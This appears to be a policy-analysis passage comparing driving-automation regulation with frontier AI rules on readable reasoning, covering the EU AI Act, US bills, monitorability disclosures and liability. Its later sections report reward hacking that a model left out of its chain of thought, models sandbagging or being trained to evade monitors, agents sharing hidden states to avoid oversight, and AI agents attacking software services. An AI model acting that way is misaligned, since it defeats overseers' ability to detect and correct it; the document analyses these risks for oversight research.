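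None of the official summaries mentions a required architecture or a readable output between sensors and driving action. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a lawyer's briefing, calls the global text technology-neutral and performance-based. In October, Japan proposed that regulators discuss end-to-end systems, meaning a single AI model that does the entire driving task. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents. Japan wants regulators to identify the issues, decide whether such systems need specific requirements, and only then consider amendments. This proposal is better evidence than the summaries or the briefing that the June texts don't already deal with these problems, since there would otherwise be little reason to start the discussion.

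A new working group, whose first meeting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, has "end-to-end AI ADS" (automated driving systems) on its list of topics. The group has until January 2029 to deliver proposals, which its mandate requires to be technology-neutral. That would make it awkward to demand an object list, but the group could still require companies to be able to explain a crash.

### China and the United States

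China is writing its own binding rules. It told the UN working party that these would follow the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The resulting standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new models with Level 3 or Level 4 systems from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' summary focuses on what the car must do when something goes wrong. For example, if a Level 3 driver doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes, try to stop at the roadside and switch on its hazard lights. For driver assistance, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025. It groups products by function, such as keeping to one lane or following a navigation route, so two products with very different software could fall into the same group.

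In the United States, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate later. None of those standards covers how well automated software drives. NHTSA asked for public comments on the proposed UN global regulation in January, but *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt it by giving written reasons. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027.

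Tesla's Cybercab shows what self-certification covers. NHTSA opened an audit query into the car's certification on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the query covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to examine the process and technical data Tesla used to certify the cars, including how far Tesla relied on the judgment that some standards don't apply to a car without pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors.

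The American rules do assume separate components, but these are physical parts such as brake pedals. A Cybercab with a readable, modular stack would face the same questions about its missing mirrors, while a conventional Tesla running the Cybercab's monolithic network would face none of them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum dealt with missing controls by amending about 90 older regulations alongside the new ones. In the United States, Tesla decided for itself which standards applied, and NHTSA is now checking that decision.

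### Did the rules shape the software?

Nvidia's classical stack, which engineers can verify against a standard, is the best sign that standards have influenced architecture. A company that sells to many carmakers has good reason to offer software that fits their usual safety process, though Nvidia also had other reasons to keep the stack.

Tesla asked Europe for an exemption for its existing system instead of redesigning it. Europe's approval rules may have delayed the product's arrival there, but if such rules had a strong effect, companies would sell more modular software in Europe than in the United States.

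The evidence that rules follow architecture is clearer. In April 2026, more than two years after Tesla's customers began receiving version 12, regulators were considering a proposal to clarify how "non-rule-based" algorithms can meet repeatability requirements for driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Japan's paper came six months later, and both respond to software that was already on the road.

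Inside Global Tech traces the drafting group's work on the June rules back to 2019, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), already combined a safety management system with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. Most of the industry was still modular then, so an inability to inspect software part by part doesn't explain why regulators chose safety cases. They seem to have wanted rules that would suit many kinds of vehicle and many legal systems, and they mostly ignored the choice between modular and monolithic software until 2026.

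### Can a safety case replace checks on each part?

A safety case can accommodate evidence from either a modular or a monolithic system. To support the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as a careful driver would, a company with a modular stack could present the perception module's miss rate, tests of the planner using correct object lists, and measurements of the brakes. A company with a monolithic network could present tests with 50,000 simulated pedestrians, 500 runs on a test track, and its fleet's record.

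There are good reasons to leave the choice open. Passing every part doesn't prove that the whole car is safe, and a rule that required an object list could keep a safer design off the road. A safety case can also be revised if in-service monitoring shows that one of its claims is wrong. The draft guidance is similarly flexible about the benchmark. It describes the careful human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator", and GlobalAutoRegs notes that companies may choose how to apply the comparison as long as they explain their method.

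One argument against relying on whole-car evidence is the number of tests it requires. Suppose a company wants to cover 50 kinds of pedestrian, 20 kinds of lighting and weather, and 40 road layouts. Testing every combination on the whole car takes 50 × 20 × 40 = 40,000 tests. If the planner sees only an object list, the company can test perception on the 1,000 combinations of pedestrian and weather, and the planner on the 40 layouts, for a total of 1,040 tests. But if learned numbers also pass from perception to planning, as they do in GM's design, a pedestrian's coat could unexpectedly affect the planned path, and the company can't be sure that the 1,040 tests are enough.

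In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends evaluating both a car's individual functions, such as localisation, scene understanding and path planning, and its overall behaviour. The report warns that data on rare situations is scarce and that manufacturers may tune their cars to pass known scenarios, so authorities should keep changing and randomising the tests. It also recommends that AI systems explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions, so that risks don't recur after engineers have identified them. The report grew out of a January 2023 meeting, before Tesla demonstrated version 12, and it doesn't explain how an authority could evaluate path planning in a network that has no separate planner.

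Updates make the difficulty worse. By a standard statistical rule, a company needs about three million hours of driving without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would need 300 days. If the company retrains its network every two months, no single version will be driven for long enough. The company then has to argue that evidence from older versions still counts, which is easier if most of the modules haven't changed.

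Regulators haven't agreed on how to treat retraining. A UN background paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that needs new validation and assessment. In October the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid having to reapprove each model update. The Dutch approach would be much cheaper for companies with monolithic networks, because any retraining can change any part of their cars' behaviour. It would also remove one of the commercial advantages of keeping modules separate.

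A safety case also needs a reviewer who can challenge it. The company that writes the case knows the system far better than the authority does, and ITF points out that most of the relevant skills are in the private sector. Type approval at least requires someone outside the company to review the argument before the car goes on sale. If the United States encouraged safety cases but kept self-certification, a weak argument might go unchallenged until after a crash.

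Whole-car evidence is probably enough to decide whether a car can go into service in conditions that its maker has tested heavily. It is much less useful for finding out what went wrong, which the UN guidance may also require. Under a clarification summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer whose car collides with something during testing must analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. Uber's engineers could have pointed to the code that discarded a pedestrian's previous positions. A company with a monolithic network might say that its training data contained too few people pushing bicycles, add 10,000 recordings and show that the new version brakes. If authorities accept that as a root cause, the rules will put little pressure on companies to keep readable parts, but such parts will be much more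 valuable if authorities ask for evidence of what the network had detected and how that affected its decision.

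## Frontier AI rules and agreements on inspectability

A carmaker seeking approval for driver assistance under the UN rules must list the units of its system and the signals between them, but it can treat the whole driving network as one unit. The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in many other fields, leaves a similar gap. Under the Act, one company is responsible for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, and another may be responsible for recruitment software built on it. This division of responsibility requires an interface between the model and the product around it, but not one inside the model.

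### What the AI Act makes companies document

The Act's strictest documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle approval law. The maker of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before selling it, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain.

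Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. One version has three parts that run in sequence. The first extracts qualifications and experience from each application, the second removes applicants without a required licence, and the third scores the rest. The other version is a single language model that reads the application and returns a score.

| Duty in the technical file | The chain | The single model |
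|---|---|---|
| Explain how software components "build on or feed into each other" | A diagram of three parts and what passes between them | One box, plus the software that feeds it applications |
| Describe the general logic and main design choices | The licence rule and the scoring criteria | What the developers trained the model to do, and on what data |
| Describe "the relevance of the different parameters" | The weight of each criterion | Hard to answer usefully |
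| Help users interpret the output | Points for each criterion | A written explanation, which may not match the real cause |
| Supply test reports | For each part and for the whole | For the whole |

The duty to explain how components fit together makes sense only if a system has several. But the file needs each item only "as applicable" to the system, so a company with one model can comply with a diagram that shows a single component. The annex doesn't define "parameters". If the word means the adjustable numbers in a network, a language model may have billions of them, and nobody could state the relevance of each. A strict authority could use this item to demand a better account of how the model scores people, but a lenient one could accept a paragraph.

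The file must also record any trade-offs the company made in meeting the Act's requirements. The points for each criterion helped people oversee the system, so a company that dropped them to make its ranking more accurate might have to record that decision. The record would be evidence that the company paid attention to the legibility tax, but having to write it wouldn't stop the company from dropping the points.

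General-purpose models have a separate list of duties, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Developers must describe a model's tasks, its "architecture and number of parameters", the format of its inputs and outputs, and its elements. A monolithic network can meet all these duties. But if the description of the architecture has to be detailed enough to show how often a model reuses its layers, the EU's AI Office could learn this about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI hasn't told the public. Under the measures quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers give information to companies that build on their models, and to the AI Office on request. A national authority checking the recruitment software could therefore get details of the underlying model through the AI Office, even if the software company had never seen them.

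### Which duties apply now

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closest to assuming that a system has separate parts, but they have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which were in force by 29 July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

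The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers can show they comply by following an official code of practice or by other suitable means.

The code comes closer than the Act to addressing readable reasoning. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess risks and reduce unacceptable ones before going further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the possible safety measures, along with filtering training data and releasing a model in stages, so a developer could choose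 a different measure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the code turns reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office.

Signatories also accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the AI Office decided that monitoring chains of thought was the state of the art, a company that made its model harder to monitor would have to show that another method worked equally well. That would constrain companies, but it depends on how the AI Office interprets a general principle.

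### The American bills

Members of Congress have put forward three main bills on frontier AI, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what a company needs before release:

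- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would rely on independent verification organisations for testing and require official approval before release.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version of July 2026, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), centred on model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports.

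None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would require or forbid a particular architecture. The bills regulate tests, release and evaluators' access. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating design, because it would let a federal AI centre, CAISI, make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could perhaps interpret this as a demand for readable reasoning. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start 18 months after passage, so a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

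Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator working inside the company would at least be better placed to find out.

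### The industry's own preference

Proposals that deal directly with architecture have come from industry groups and researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by an association of leading AI developers, recommends that companies "prefer architectures that require CoTs [chains of thought] for serial reasoning." This recommendation applies until researchers can read a network's internal numbers about as well as its text. The brief also recommends that developers publish monitorability tests and avoid training the reasoning to look nice.

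The brief gives the example of a developer who might choose not to make a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. This is an easy case, and commercial decisions are more likely to involve a large saving and an uncertain loss of readability. The architectural preference also begins with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. It names no one to check whether companies follow them. A company could adopt looping to cut its computing bill and still say it had followed the brief, because all else was not equal.

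### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask companies to report more specific evidence. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates:

- **Access.** Can qualified outsiders read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the architecture?
- **Naturalness.** How easily can a person follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4? A language model gives the scores, after its developers have calibrated it against human ratings.
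- **Faithfulness.** Does the text reflect the real reasoning? One test gives the model a hint and checks whether the text mentions it. Another alters the reasoning to see whether the answer gets worse. A third rewords it, because a drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
- **Detection.** What share of harmful actions gets past the monitor?
- **Uplift.** How much better does the monitor do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone?

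The July version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from the ICML machine-learning conference, asked for access to the reasoning but didn't list the architecture in its summary. The November version treats details of the architecture as essential because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while depending on it less.

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by October. All three companies had reported uplift fully and the other four indicators only in part. They used different tests and definitions, so an outsider can't rank them. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own private tests. This makes access the most important indicator, because nobody else can check the other four without the raw text.

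Davies and Bearman don't prescribe the tests because they want companies to use the best methods available, and they think a fixed test would be easier to game. But this leaves a company free to pick the test or comparison that makes its model look best. For example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for length. A model with more control could hide more. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test didn't exist yet.

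### Reporting opaque serial depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report opaque serial depth, the longest run of computing steps without readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that no customer uses. Abandoning a design is usually cheaper for a company at the prototype stage than after release.

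To protect trade secrets, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, such as "about twice as deep as Google's Gemma 3 27B", without revealing the number of layers or loops. Outside evaluators wouldn't have to see the design. Redwood Research thinks they could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures, but interviewers would learn only what employees know and are willing to tell.

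Depth measures what a design allows, so Redwood Research also wants stress tests of what the model does. Testers would give the model an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, then see whether it could complete the side task without a monitor noticing. They would begin with a simple instruction not to get caught, then improve it. Finally, they would train the model to evade the monitor, because it might otherwise hide its ability by performing badly on purpose. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.

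A company could keep its depth figure low and still make its systems hard to monitor. For example, several copies of a model could communicate without text by sharing parts of their stored hidden numbers, which would add little depth. Redwood Research recognises this loophole and asks companies to describe how their agents communicate. It also wants each company to publish a policy on trading monitorability for performance and to say roughly how much it invests in opaque designs. But a company could meet the request for a policy by publishing one that permits every profitable trade.

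### When a better score means less information

A company may also damage the chain of thought by trying to improve its score. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

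Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end. A monitor that looked for hacks in the text would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end. The company could report a 10 per cent fall in hacking when hacking had risen by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

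A rule that rewards a high naturalness score could produce the same result if companies train their models to meet it. Davies and Bearman's faithfulness and detection tests might reveal the problem, provided the tests include harmful actions the researchers can identify without the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about publishing raw reasoning, which it doesn't recommend because companies might then tidy the text for the public.

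### Why a pledge is hard to keep

The robotaxi example showed that a company may drop readable parts even when doing so harms society. With frontier models, the companies can also lose. Suppose a more opaque architecture saves each of two rivals $100 million a year in computing. A company that adopts it alone also takes $200 million of profit from the other. Each company values readable reasoning at $150 million a year because it helps engineers catch faults. The table shows the first company's gain or loss in millions of dollars. All figures are invented.

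| | Rival stays readable | Rival becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stays readable** | 0 | −200 |
| **Company becomes opaque** | +150 | −50 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $150 million better off with the opaque design. The same is true for the rival, so both switch and each loses $50 million. Both would gain from an agreement to stay readable, but each would also gain by breaking it, especially if the other couldn't tell. Davies and Bearman describe the same difficulty among real developers. Most seem to consider monitorability important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that the others will too.

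No leading lab appears to have made a binding commitment to keep its models' reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum's norms are recommendations. OpenAI's Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, according to Constantin, but OpenAI hasn't specified a limit on further losses of monitorability. Davies and Bearman quote other companies' statements, but these concern access. Google DeepMind "may" let outsiders see raw reasoning if doing so is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share details of an architecture that are highly relevant to risk, but it warns that such details could easily leak. Neither statement would stop a company from choosing a more opaque design.

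A coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Its letter, published by ARI (2026), asks for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

### Antitrust law

A joint pledge also carries a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors.

If rival companies pledged to avoid looping, they would be agreeing to give up a way of cutting costs, and their customers would probably pay part of the difference. Company lawyers could reasonably worry about that, even if the pledge was meant to improve safety.

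Redwood Research asks each company to publish its own policy, which should carry less antitrust risk than a joint pledge because no company has to promise anything to another. A legal requirement would carry even less risk, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a stronger argument against relying on joint pledges than against protecting readable reasoning.

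### Mandatory disclosure

Disclosure lets each company see whether its rivals are keeping their word. In the example, it would prevent the switch if the reaction of customers, investors and employees to an opaque design cost the company more than $150 million. Disclosure could also deter a company that knew its rival would respond quickly. But with reports only every six months, a company could profit from a hidden switch for up to half a year.

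The Astra release suggests that bad publicity alone is too weak a deterrent, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. OpenAI reported the fall in monitorability and drew considerable criticism, but it had already decided to release the model. Regulators might do more with the same information, for example by requiring extra monitoring when a model's depth rises sharply. Companies would also find mandatory reports harder to abandon after an embarrassing result than the voluntary ones they publish now.

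Disclosure could also discourage readable designs. Lambin and Raizonville's model of audits implies that a company may prefer an opaque design if readable reasoning mainly helps the auditor find violations. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating missing evidence as a reason for more testing.

### A required architecture

If the law made both companies keep their models' reasoning readable, neither could take the other's $200 million, and each would give up only a $100 million saving, which is less than readable reasoning is worth to it. Requiring an architecture is therefore the most direct answer to the competitive problem, but it is also the hardest rule to write well. A rule that only required a chain of thought would allow text that had little to do with the answer. A limit on opaque serial depth would be harder to evade, but a low limit might also ban ordinary models with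 more layers, and a high one might rule out very little.

Requiring a fixed design could also block safer ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, which trains a model on its reasoning steps as well as the result. This might improve safety even though it puts training pressure on the chain of thought. Researchers may also learn to read a model's hidden numerical states more reliably than its text, and a law that required text would then favor the less reliable method.

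Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest a more flexible rule in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, they want companies or regulators to preserve transparent architectures, and would require a developer that departs from the chain of thought to show that its model is no harder to monitor. This seems better than a permanent ban, but it needs tests that a company can't easily game, and Cotra doubts that good enough methods exist yet.

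A national rule would also leave foreign competitors free to use the cheaper design. Governments could respond with an international agreement, or at least refuse to buy models whose reasoning their own evaluators can't monitor. If the rule were temporary, capabilities might jump when it was repealed, because companies that had kept building data centres while it held back opaque designs could apply all that computing power to those designs at once.

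### Liability

Liability would leave the choice of architecture to the company. In the example, it would have to raise the value of readable reasoning from $150 million to more than $300 million, because a company that keeps its reasoning readable when its competitors don't gives up both the saving and the customers. Ordinary damages might not be enough. They would also help only if companies expected readable reasoning to prevent harm, since a company could otherwise spend the money on insurance.

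The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This may spare injured people from proving what happened inside the model, but they would still need to know that a model had harmed them and whose model it was. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026. Independent researchers discovered only months later that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

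Readable reasoning can shorten such delays, but only if somebody reads it. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. A liability rule could therefore treat a company more severely if it had readable reasoning and didn't monitor it. But this would give the company a reason to prefer a model without readable reasoning, unless the law treated that choice at least as severely.
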